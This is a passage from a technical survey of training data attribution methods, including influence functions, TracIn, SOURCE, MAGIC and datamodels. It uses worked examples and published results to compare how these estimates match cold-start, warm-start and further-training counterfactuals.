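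It makes sense that Grad-Dot would do well at first. After one step of gradient descent, removing an example changes the parameters by a constant times that example's gradient, so the effect on the test loss is proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the test loss gradient. Curvature affects only later steps, where it limits movement in some directions more than in others.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a suitable level of damping might combine the advantages of both kinds of estimate. They used 0.01 because it worked better than the 0.001 in the 2022 experiments, and they saw the similarity rise as they increased the damping. In a flat direction, damping of $\lambda$ roughly matches a run whose learning rate times its number of steps is $1/\lambda$, or 100 in this case. Ten epochs of further training for the CIFAR-10 network took nearly 1,000 steps at a learning rate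 of 0.04, a product of only about 39. The chosen damping would therefore suit a run more than twice as long, and the mismatch would be even larger after one epoch.

Agreement was much worse for images and text than for tabular data, and the measured effects had a different pattern. On SST-2, almost all the effects were close to zero and only one or two examples had a substantial effect. The simple gradient methods struggled to reproduce this. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, on the image and text datasets, one could argue that none of the methods really resembles further training.

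Averaging over more seeds raised the similarity in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. Some of the disagreement in earlier studies must therefore have come from noise in the retraining results. But agreement on images and text remained low even with 100 seeds, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

The researchers also compared the estimates with retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy datasets and found almost no correlation. Noise may have contributed to that result as well. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* used a different estimator on the concrete dataset and found a strong correlation only after averaging over many seeds.

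These results make the 2022 findings look less favourable to influence functions. Bae and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.92 with corrected warm starts, but only in small networks, and they did not check whether a simpler method would do better. Wei and colleagues found that a simpler method often does better when further training is short. The high correlations with the PBRF still hold, but they no longer look like good evidence that the estimates predict the results of further training in a large network.

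### Solver error in later experiments

The solver errors in the 2022 experiments were small partly because the researchers used the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which is easier to solve with because it has no negative curvature, and adjusted LiSSA's settings until it converged. With the full Hessian, the solver error for the concrete network rose from 0.001 to 0.017, still much smaller than that network's warm-start and non-convergence gaps, which were both about 0.08.

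When Schioppa and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method with the full Hessian, their estimates had no predictive power at any step of retraining. Conjugate gradient assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction, which was not true of their networks. They switched to conjugate residual, a closely related method that does not need this assumption, and the estimates then predicted the first few steps of retraining.

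The match with further training also depended on the solver. LiSSA gave consistently worse results with the full Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix. It also seemed to get worse as the models grew. EK-FAC did as well as LiSSA or better on the largest tabular dataset, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, but worse on the other three. It is hard to tell how much of this is solver error, because a more accurate solution to the damped problem is not necessarily closer to the result of further training.

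Single-checkpoint TRAK also did badly, but this is not a fair test of the full method, which averages over several models. Park and colleagues evaluated the full method with the LDS instead.

### What language-model estimates have been checked against

Most of these experiments used small networks, and there is less evidence for larger language models. The transformer in the 2022 study had only two layers, and Bae and colleagues reported its gaps and errors but not its correlations with retraining. The transformer was also the only network whose linearization error exceeded about 0.001, so we can't assume that the formula approximates the PBRF as well in language models as it did in image classifiers.

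Two studies that fine-tuned BERT to label short texts as positive or negative provide more direct evidence. The estimates predicted only the first few steps of retraining in one study and agreed poorly with further training in the other. Labeling texts this way is a much narrower task than generating text, and neither study measured the effect of BERT's original pretraining data.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which covers models with up to 52 billion parameters, checked its estimates against the PBRF, so the checks don't measure how well the estimates would match a cold start, a plain warm start or further training.

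Direct checks on such models would take a huge amount of compute, since measuring the effects of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs in the small *LoRIF* experiment and about 1,000 GPU hours of further training for BERT.

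## Estimators that follow the whole training run

Deleting B from the two-point model and retraining from scratch changes the test prediction by −1, but the influence-function formula gives zero. The formula uses only the final weights, and the fact that B was the only example that ever moved the second weight can be seen only in the training run. Several estimators use the steps of the run to estimate how the final model would have differed without an example, so they can address cold-start questions without retraining for each one.

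### Adding up an example's steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the simplest of these estimators. If each training step uses a single example, the ideal TracIn score of a training example $z_k$ is the total fall in test loss over the steps that used $z_k$. The scores of all the examples therefore add up to the fall in test loss over the whole run.

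When the steps are small, each one lowers the test loss by roughly the learning rate times the product of two gradients, which gives the formula

$$\text{TracIn}(z_k)=\sum_{t\,:\,z_k\text{ used at step }t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta_t).$$

With batches, each term must also be divided by the batch size. In a small MNIST network, this approximation of the change in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

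Few people save the parameters after every step, so the practical version calculates the gradient products at a few checkpoints. With only the final checkpoint, it ranks examples as Grad-Dot does. Pruthi and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one did, because the gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

A positive TracIn score marks a helpful example, as in the convention used here, but it doesn't measure the effect of deleting that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that TracIn treats the training set as fixed and tracks how the model changes during training. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage when a dataset contains near-copies, since deleting one copy may change nothing even if the copies together have a large effect.

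The two-point model shows what goes wrong if we read the sums as deletion effects. Only B moves the second weight, so B's gradients raised it from 0 to 1. They always move both weights equally, so they also raised the first weight by 1, and A's updates to that weight cancelled out over the run. On this reading, we would expect training without B to leave both weights at 0, but a real cold start ends at $(1,0)$. TracIn is right about the second weight, which the influence function missed, but wrong about the first, because A would have raised that weight by itself without B.

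### How one step changes the later ones

Schioppa and colleagues show that TracIn omits how removing one gradient changes all the later ones. Its sum does not depend on the order of the steps, even though an early change has more time to grow or fade than a late one.

Their Theorem 2 supplies the missing term. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change as $z_k$ loses weight, with the initial parameters and the batches held fixed. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on $z_k$ at step $t$, and $H_t$ the Hessian of the loss used at that step. Then, with signs chosen for removing an example,

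$$r_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,g_t-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,H_t\,r_t .$$

The first sum contains the gradients that TracIn adds up, and the second is the correction for later steps. We can also calculate the response one step at a time, starting from $r_0=0$:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\,g_t .$$

Take the model that fits the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6. We start at $\theta=0$, use all four numbers at every step and set the learning rate to 0.5. The Hessian is 1, so each step halves whatever change has built up so far. The gradient for the 6 is $\theta_t-6$, which is −6, −4.5 and −3.75 at the first three steps. The response is therefore

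$$r_1=-3,\qquad r_2=-1.5-2.25=-3.75,\qquad r_3=-1.875-1.875=-3.75.$$

Dividing by four gives the estimated effect of removing the 6, which we can compare with a run where the 6 has zero weight from the start.

| Steps | Model with the 6 | Model without it | Actual change | TracIn's sum | Full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0.750 | −0.750 | −0.750 | −0.750 |
| 2 | 2.250 | 1.219 | −1.031 | −1.313 | −0.938 |
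| 3 | 2.625 | 1.512 | −1.113 | −1.781 | −0.938 |
| No limit | 3 | 2 | −1 | grows without limit | −0.750 |

All three changes agree after one step. After that, TracIn's sum gets too large because it omits the pull of the other numbers, which grows as the model moves away from them. The full recursion includes this pull and settles at −0.75, which equals the influence-function estimate. The recursion is still a first-order estimate, so it has the same leverage error as the influence function for full removal.

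Calculating the final response in this way is called unrolled differentiation. The forward recursion needs little memory but has to run separately for every training example. The backward recursion covers all the examples together but needs the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the largest network anyone had applied the exact method to had 300,000 parameters.

### Treating stretches of training as constant

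*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute needed for the calculation with a method called SOURCE. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the example's gradient as roughly constant within each.

Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g$ for the example. At each step, the example contributes $\eta\bar g/N$ on average, and every later step in the segment multiplies that contribution by $I-\eta\bar H$. Adding up the contributions gives a geometric series:

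$$\bar r=\frac1N\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\eta\,(I-\eta\bar H)^{j}\,\bar g=\frac1N\big[I-(I-\eta\bar H)^K\big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g\;\approx\;\frac1N\big[I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big]\bar H^{-1}\bar g .$$

In a direction with curvature $\mu$, this multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\eta K\mu})/\mu$. The factor is close to $1/\mu$ when the curvature is high, as in the ordinary influence function, and approaches $\eta K$ as the curvature goes to zero.

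A damped influence function has the same two limits if we set $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, the damping that resembles a warm start of $K$ steps. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the factors compare as follows:

| Curvature | SOURCE | Damped, λ = 0.1 | Undamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |

The SOURCE factor is never more than about 30% larger than the damped one. With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore close to a damped influence function, except that it averages the Hessian and the gradient over the run instead of taking them from the final model. This similarity also gives a reason to choose a particular amount of damping, which people otherwise have to tune by hand.

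With several segments, SOURCE also estimates how much of an early change to the parameters survives. Each later segment multiplies the change by $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$. If $\eta K=10$ in the last segment, a change from an earlier segment keeps about 90% of its size in a direction with curvature 0.01 but almost nothing in a direction with curvature 1. An influence function at the final parameters can't make this distinction. The distinction matters for models trained in stages, where a second dataset may overwrite some of what the model learned from the first.

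SOURCE's counterfactual mixes the two cold starts. Its derivation averages over batch orders but keeps the initial parameters fixed. To include the effect of initialisation, Bae and colleagues average the scores of separately trained models. The derivation also assumes that the gradients and Hessians at different steps are statistically independent, although the parameters change little between successive steps of a real run.

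They tested SOURCE with the LDS, using six checkpoints, three segments and EK-FAC for the curvature. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE did better than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on regression, image and language tasks. When every method's scores were averaged over ten models, it came first on every task except CIFAR-10. They then stopped training some networks after three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on these networks, as expected, since their formula assumes convergence. SOURCE was still the best. When networks were trained on two datasets in turn, it also did well at predicting the effect of removing data from the first.

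Every method scored much lower when the test removed a single example instead of a larger group, possibly because of noise in the retrained models.

### Replaying the run backwards

SOURCE replaces thousands of training steps with a few averages. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for single-model attribution, instead calculates the exact derivative of one recorded run.

MAGIC starts from the measured output of the final model and works back to the first step. For plain gradient descent, let $a_t$ be the sensitivity of the final output to the parameters after $t$ steps. It begins as the gradient of the output at the trained parameters, and going back one step gives

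$$a_t=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,a_{t+1}.$$

At each step, the product $\eta_t\,a_{t+1}^{\top}g_t$ is the example's contribution to the final response, and the example's score is the sum of these contributions. In the example of the mean of four numbers, the output is the model's parameter. The sensitivities for the third, second and first steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the 6 contributes −1.875, −1.125 and −0.75 at those steps, which add up to −3.75, as before. The same three sensitivities also give the scores of the 1, the 2 and the 3, so one backward pass is enough for the whole training set.

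For an optimiser such as Adam, the calculation must also include the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. An algorithm called REPLAY avoids storing the training state at every step by saving some states and recomputing the rest as it works backwards through the run. For a run of $T$ steps, it needs computation equivalent to about $T+T\log T$ training steps, but the number of saved states grows only with $\log T$.

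Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing random 1% samples of the training set, retraining with the same seed each time and comparing the predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions and responses, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the losses well, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude.

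Removing up to 20% of the data lowered the correlation, as we would expect from an exact derivative, which describes small changes very accurately and larger ones less well.

When the seed is fixed and the training procedure is smooth, a linear estimate can predict the results of cold starts in deep networks very accurately. This makes it less plausible that cold starts are simply unpredictable. EK-FAC's poor results on the same runs must then come largely from using only the final model and approximating its curvature, not from linearity.

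### From groups to single examples

A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and predicting the effect of removing that many is different from predicting the effect of removing one. If the effects add up, random groups and single images should give about the same correlation. But some sources of error may be just as large for one image as for 500.

If all of MAGIC's remaining error on CIFAR-10 were of this kind, the correlation would fall from 0.96 to about 0.15 when we removed single images. A correlation of 0.96 implies an error variance of about 8.5% of the variance in the predicted effects. For single images, the variance in the predicted effects would be about 500 times smaller, but the error would stay the same. If the error came from the linear approximation instead, it would shrink as we removed fewer images, and the correlation would stay high. We can't tell from the 1% experiment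 which of these is closer to the truth.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the effects of single examples directly. They removed an example from one training step, kept everything else the same and compared the resulting change in a validation loss with the estimated change. Their estimator is a less computationally demanding form of unrolled differentiation, adapted to AdamW, the optimiser used for most modern models. Earlier versions assumed plain gradient descent even for models trained with AdamW. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model.

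| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW version | Plain gradient descent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
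| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often made more difference. The estimates were also better for examples used late in the run, because errors had fewer steps left to build up. The high correlations are partly due to easier conditions, since a model trained with a very low learning rate changes less. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation and found that hardware effects, such as rounding, were relatively small.

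MAGIC calculates its derivative differently, so we can't use these figures to judge how well it would predict single removals. They do show that fixing the seed isn't enough to make the effects of single examples easy to predict.

A score from one run may differ from the average over seeds, and averaging MAGIC's scores would take a new training run and replay for every seed.

### The cost of more than one query

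One replay gives the scores for one measured output. In practice, it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so explaining a thousand predictions would take as much compute as several thousand training runs. For a single CIFAR-10 prediction, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. Their running times hardly change with the number of predictions, so they would take less total time than MAGIC beyond roughly 20 to 100 predictions.

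Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by using the linearity of differentiation. If we start the backward pass from a weighted sum of the gradients for several predictions, it returns the same weighted sum of their scores. Suppose that, for two training examples, one prediction has true scores $(4,0)$ and another has $(4,2)$. One replay from the sum of their gradients gives $(8,2)$. We estimate each prediction's scores by the nearest multiple of $(8,2)$, which gives about $(3.8,0.9)$ and $(4.2,1.1)$. These estimates are approximate, but they require one replay instead of two.

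Finding the nearest multiple requires some information about the unknown scores, which comes from an additional forward pass through the run. The savings depend on how similar the predictions are, because a few weighted sums could not recover all their scores if those scores had nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the sums. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error in the scores, so predictions with large effects count most. SPELL is designed to maximise the average LDS, which counts every prediction equally. Each did better than the available alternatives on the measure it was designed for, both for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and for a 92-million-parameter language model trained on short stories.

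### When the derivative grows too large

Multiplying by $I-\eta_t H_t$ at every step shrinks a change in directions with moderate positive curvature but amplifies it in directions with negative curvature. Over a long run, even slow growth can make the exact derivative useless.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues ran into this problem in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), when they trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, and the test problems required adding and then multiplying. In a run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the sensitivity grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step back through training. At 0.5% per step, a quantity that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 18,000 steps. Nearly 45% of the 512-token training blocks had no finite score.

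Limiting the size of the sensitivity during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives. The resulting scores had an LDS of 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Neither was distinguishable from chance, but each was computed from only 12 retrained subsets, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Stronger damping in the optimiser made the training itself more stable, but the model then never learned the arithmetic task.

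Lee and colleagues got much better results when they differentiated through only a short part of training. They started from a saved checkpoint of a 152-million-parameter model, trained it for 100 steps on new data and predicted the effect of removing some of that data. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four periods they tested and at least 0.99 in three of them. Grad-Dot scores from a single checkpoint were close to useless on the same tests, so following even 100 steps made a large difference. With the smaller model, the LDS was −0.08 for a window of 400 steps, though the batch size also changed.

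An influence estimate over a short window of training answers a different question from a cold start, because the counterfactual model has still trained on everything before the checkpoint. The window makes the derivative usable by holding the earlier part of training fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do when they train for a few hundred steps before the measured run begins.

The scores were also specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, correlations between the old and new rankings of the same blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. This is strong evidence against using scores from one seed to predict effects under another.

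Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable. Worked examples of arithmetic, for instance, were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The category mattered even though its average score was close to zero. When the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which may explain part of this difference.

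### Learning the answer from many retrained models

Another group of estimators avoids differentiating through a run by training many models on random subsets of the data. Datamodels fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Every retrained model provides information about every example, so there is no need to repeat the runs for each one.

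If the models are trained with different seeds, the regression coefficients estimate an effect averaged over those seeds. This is the effect of adding an example to a random subset, which may differ from the effect of removing it from the full dataset. For instance, an example with a near-copy may matter more in a random half of the data, because the near-copy may be missing.

TRAK ensembles need fewer models because they use gradients as well. In the tests of SOURCE, TRAK combined ten models trained on random halves of the data. Averaging scores over ten models greatly improved the LDS of TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. This makes sense because the LDS compares the scores with outputs averaged over seeds, and a single model's scores include chance effects of its training run.

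### Influence functions as the limit of a long run

In the example with the mean, the full recursion settled at the influence-function estimate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that this can also happen when the loss is not convex. If a run of stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum, its response approaches the inverse-Hessian formula at that minimum, plus a component in directions with no curvature, which the formula ignores by using a pseudo-inverse. The theorem requires several conditions:

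- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and do not change too abruptly.
- The learning rates shrink, slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite.
- The parameters and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions with no curvature.
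- Curvatures at the minima may be zero, but the others stay above some fixed positive number.
- Near the minima, very small gradient steps converge quickly enough that the distance still to go, added up over time, remains bounded.

If training converges to a saddle point instead, the response should grow without limit.

The theorem weakens the purely local reading of influence functions in one respect. The response covers the whole run from the initial parameters, so it is the derivative of a same-seed cold start. When the conditions hold and the zero-curvature component has little effect on the output, a formula that uses only the final model gives nearly the same derivative. In the paper's test on the network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 as training went on, and the zero-curvature component barely affected the predictions.

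Influence functions can also be interpreted when training is random. Different seeds lead to different minima, and adding the influence-function shift to each trained model gives an approximate sample of the models that training on slightly reweighted data would produce. A second theorem supports a similar conclusion without following a training run. It assumes that the parameters come from a distribution concentrated around the global minima of the loss, and that the example's loss is the same at all of them. For a small enough change in the example's weight, the influence function then gives close to the best possible shift.

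But both theorems concern small changes in weight, and deleting an example can be a large change. For the two-point model trained from $(0,0)$ at a learning rate of 0.1, the table compares the actual effect of leaving out B with the estimate from the exact derivative of the run.

| Training steps | Actual effect on the second weight | Estimate from the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.390 | −0.313 |
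| 20 | −0.768 | −0.282 |
| 100 | −0.960 | −0.061 |
| No limit | −1 | 0 |

The derivative converges to zero, the influence-function value, as the theorem predicts. The actual effect converges to −1 because training ends in a different place only when B is removed completely. An estimator that follows the run from the beginning is therefore accurate after 5 steps but not after 100.

The condition that the response stays bounded may also fail in large networks. Lee and colleagues found steady exponential growth over tens of thousands of steps, and Schioppa and colleagues measured exponential divergence when they continued training BERT and a ResNet. The response showed no sign of settling in these networks. Neither result disproves a theorem about infinitely long training with shrinking learning rates, but real runs end after a finite number of steps.

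## How the choice of retraining changes the verdict on an example

Two attribution methods can rank the same training examples in very different orders without either being wrong, because they may estimate different quantities. Li and colleagues build a framework around this possibility, in which a question about influence has three parts:

- the **behaviour**, which is the measured output whose change we want to explain
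- the **intervention**, such as removing the example or giving it extra weight
- the **counterfactual training process**, which produces a new model after the intervention.

Let $B(q,\theta)$ be the behaviour on a test input $q$, and let $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ be the model that the process produces after an intervention on $z_k$. The influence of $z_k$ is then

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q,\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q,\hat\theta)\big],$$

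where the average covers any randomness in training or evaluation. If the behaviour is the test loss and the intervention is removal, this is a leave-one-out effect, and the training process decides which one.

If two methods share all three parts and still disagree, at least one of them contains an approximation error, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If any part differs, both methods may be exactly right. Li and colleagues call the second case a specification mismatch.

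### Exact answers that disagree

Li and colleagues trained a weight-penalized logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images until its gradient was almost zero. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images three times by their effect on that image's loss, using one gradient step from the trained weights, then five steps, then the inverse-Hessian response. They repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

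| Model | Compared with one step | Kendall's tau | Overlap of top 5% | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 |
| Logistic regression | Inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 |
| Convolutional network | Five steps | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Convolutional network | Inverse Hessian | 0.058 | 0.283 | 0.529 |

A tau of 0.043 means that the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings order only 52% of pairs the same way. They agree more at the top, where they share 38% of their examples, compared with about 5% for two unrelated rankings. Someone who inspects only the most influential images would therefore notice less disagreement than the tau suggests.

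The settings help explain the pattern. With the step size of 0.1 used here, the damping of 0.01 roughly corresponds to 1,000 steps, so curvature matters far more than it does over one or five steps.

All three procedures start from the trained model, so the experiment compares local procedures with one another and does not measure the difference between cold and warm starts. In the logistic regression, cold and warm starts would end at the same minimum, and the network experiment included no cold starts.

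Li and colleagues also compared removing an example from the network's training with giving it extra weight. The two interventions should have opposite effects on the test loss, but they did for only 5% to 11% of examples, and the two rankings were unrelated. In most cases, both moved the loss in the same direction, probably because the network had not finished training and optimising it further changed the loss whatever happened to the example. Further training would remove this shared change.

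Changing the measured behaviour also reorders the examples. With the intervention and the training process fixed, the tau between the rankings by test loss and by logit was 0.408 in the logistic regression and 0.501 in the network.

The framework can make almost any score look correct, which is a weakness. Li and colleagues show, for instance, that the similarity between two images' features is the exact effect of taking a single gradient step that raises the last layer's output for the training image, regardless of its label. A mismatch excuses a method only if someone has a use for the quantity it estimates. Nobody trains a classifier this way, so the score's exactness is no reason to use it.

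### Where the verdicts differ

We can predict how the verdict on some kinds of example will depend on the retraining procedure. The table assumes that we remove one example from a trained neural network's training set and retrain too briefly for a weight penalty to erase the effect of the starting point.

| Example | Cold start | Warm start | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted almost perfectly, only source of its content | Large effect | Little or none | Small |
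| One of two exact duplicates | Small | Small | Small, and equal for both copies |
| Mislabelled outlier | Large effect on its own prediction | Depends on how strongly other examples pull against it | Often ranks high |
| Used early, effect preserved | Large | Possibly none | Possibly small |
| Used early, effect erased | Small | Possibly large | Possibly large |
| Used only in pretraining | Unknown if pretraining is repeated, zero if it is not | Zero on the fine-tuning data | Depends on the loss behind the Hessian |

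Researchers have measured some of the cold-start effects and tested how well influence functions find mislabelled examples. Most of the other entries are based on reasoning.

### The only source of its content

Some training examples teach a model something that no other example does. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such examples in image datasets. They define the memorisation of a training image as how much less likely a model is to classify it correctly when the image is left out of training. A score near 1 means the model gets the image right only if it has trained on it.

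Measuring each image's influence separately would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This comparison estimates the image's effect under cold-start training, averaged over random seeds and random subsets of the data.

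About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang searched for memorised images that raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found such effects on 1,462 ImageNet test images, and 1,298 of these depended on one training image. When they removed all the CIFAR-100 training images with effects this large and retrained, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

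"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" also tests a faster procedure, which shows how much the choice of retraining can matter. The procedure trains one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeps its internal features, and trains only a new last layer on each random subset. It gave 38 images memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining.

The images were just as important as before, because they had already shaped the features, and leaving them out of the last layer's training did not undo that. The new last layers reached 75.8% accuracy on test images, almost the same as the network trained on everything, while full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%.

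This was not a warm start as defined here, because the last layer began with random weights and the other layers were frozen. The random weights probably made little difference, since the loss is convex when only the last layer is trained. Freezing the other layers matters more, because a full warm start could remove some of the memorised information from them and so might find more than 38 images.

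An invented case gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and its logit for one test image is a single parameter that starts at zero. Only one training example affects this parameter, and there is no weight penalty. Each step raises the parameter by $0.1(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. After 10,000 steps, the logit is 6.90 and $p$ is 99.9%.

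A cold start without the example leaves the logit at zero and the prediction at 50%. A warm start leaves it at 6.90, because nothing else moves it. The influence function divides the example's gradient by the curvature, which gives a fall of

$$\frac{1-p}{p(1-p)}=\frac1p\approx1.$$

As the model becomes more confident, the gradient and the curvature shrink together, so the estimate stays close to 1 however high the logit gets. Damping makes the estimate even smaller.

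The table gives the change in the logit for this case and for one in which the training set contains two copies of the example. Further training lasts 10,000 steps, and the damping is 0.001, which matches that number of steps.

| What we delete | Cold start | Plain warm start, 10,000 steps | Further training | Influence function, undamped | Influence function, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only copy | −6.90 | 0 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
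| One of two copies | −0.70 | +0.41 | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Both copies | −7.60 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

For the only copy, the further-training effect is only a tenth of the cold-start effect. It is not zero, because the model would have become more confident if the example had stayed in the training data.

### One of two exact duplicates

When an example is duplicated, the cold-start effect of deleting one copy falls from 6.90 to 0.70, because the model learns nearly the same thing from the remaining copy and the prediction stays above 99.8%. The influence estimate only halves. Duplicating an example could therefore lower it much further in a cold-start ranking than in a ranking by influence functions.

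A plain warm start gives the wrong sign because the remaining copy keeps raising the logit during the extra steps. Subtracting the result of a run that keeps both copies corrects this.

Whichever method we use, we can't measure the two copies' combined effect by scoring them one at a time. The cold-start effects of the single deletions add up to −1.40, but deleting both copies changes the logit by −7.60. If a data owner's text appears twice in a training set, removing one copy at a time would greatly understate its contribution.

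The random subsets in Feldman and Zhang's experiment can make a duplicate look more important, because about 30% of the networks that lack one copy also lack the other. If a model needs at least one copy to classify the image correctly, the image would get a memorisation score of about 0.3, above the threshold of 0.25, although deleting one copy from the full dataset would have almost no effect.

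In a same-seed cold start, the copy the run used earlier may matter less than the later one. Wang and colleagues explain that an early example tends to lose influence when the model later trains on similar data. Their example is a text about quantum computing, which would have less effect on the final model if many more texts on the subject followed.

Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in GPT-2, which they trained on Wikipedia text for three epochs. They used a passage about a military video game as both a training example and the test input. After the second and third epochs, their estimator ranked the passage itself as the most valuable training example for predicting it, but after the first epoch it ranked a passage about war history higher. They attribute the first-epoch ranking to when the model saw the passage in that epoch, since later training had removed much of its effect.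 These rankings are estimates, not retraining results.

Removing an example from one of several epochs is a little like removing one of several duplicates, because the other uses remain. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving examples out of only the last epoch and of leaving them out of every epoch, using a small MNIST network and a fixed batch order. Their estimates, which follow the training run, correlated well with the measured effects in both tests. The influence-function scores were the same for both tests and correlated very weakly with either set of results.

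### A mislabelled outlier

If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", a network will usually learn the label only by memorising it. A network retrained from scratch without the photograph should classify it as a dog, so the cold-start effect on the photograph's own prediction is large. Consistent with this, Feldman and Zhang found that images with memorisation scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

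A local method can find mislabelled examples too, as Bae and colleagues showed with the PBRF. They trained a perceptron on a tenth of MNIST, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They then ranked the images by self-influence, which is how much removing an image changes the loss on that image. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size. Influence functions gave similar results.

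Local methods probably succeed here because a wrong label conflicts with the rest of the data. Correctly labelled images of dogs keep pushing the network to predict "dog" for the mislabelled photograph, so it tends to keep a higher loss and a larger gradient than ordinary images. Its influence estimate can therefore rank near the top even when the estimate is far too small.

But the test does not measure how accurate the estimates were, because finding mislabelled images requires only a rough ranking. Bae and colleagues compared their methods only with random checking, so ranking images by their current loss might have worked as well.

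The warm-start verdict depends on how completely the network has fitted its data. If the correctly labelled dogs still have noticeable gradients, they will move the prediction back towards "dog" once the photograph is removed. If the network fits every image almost perfectly, the remaining gradients are small, and it may keep predicting the wrong label for a long time. Wei and colleagues' mixed results from using further training to look for mislabelled examples partly fit this account.

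A high self-influence score also doesn't mean an example is harmful. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed may score as high as a mislabelled one, because the network has to memorise both. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images that were most memorised, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number of random images. To tell a harmful outlier from a useful one, we have to measure its effect on predictions for other images.

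### An example that mattered early

An example's effect can change during training, and even reverse sign. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* shows this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

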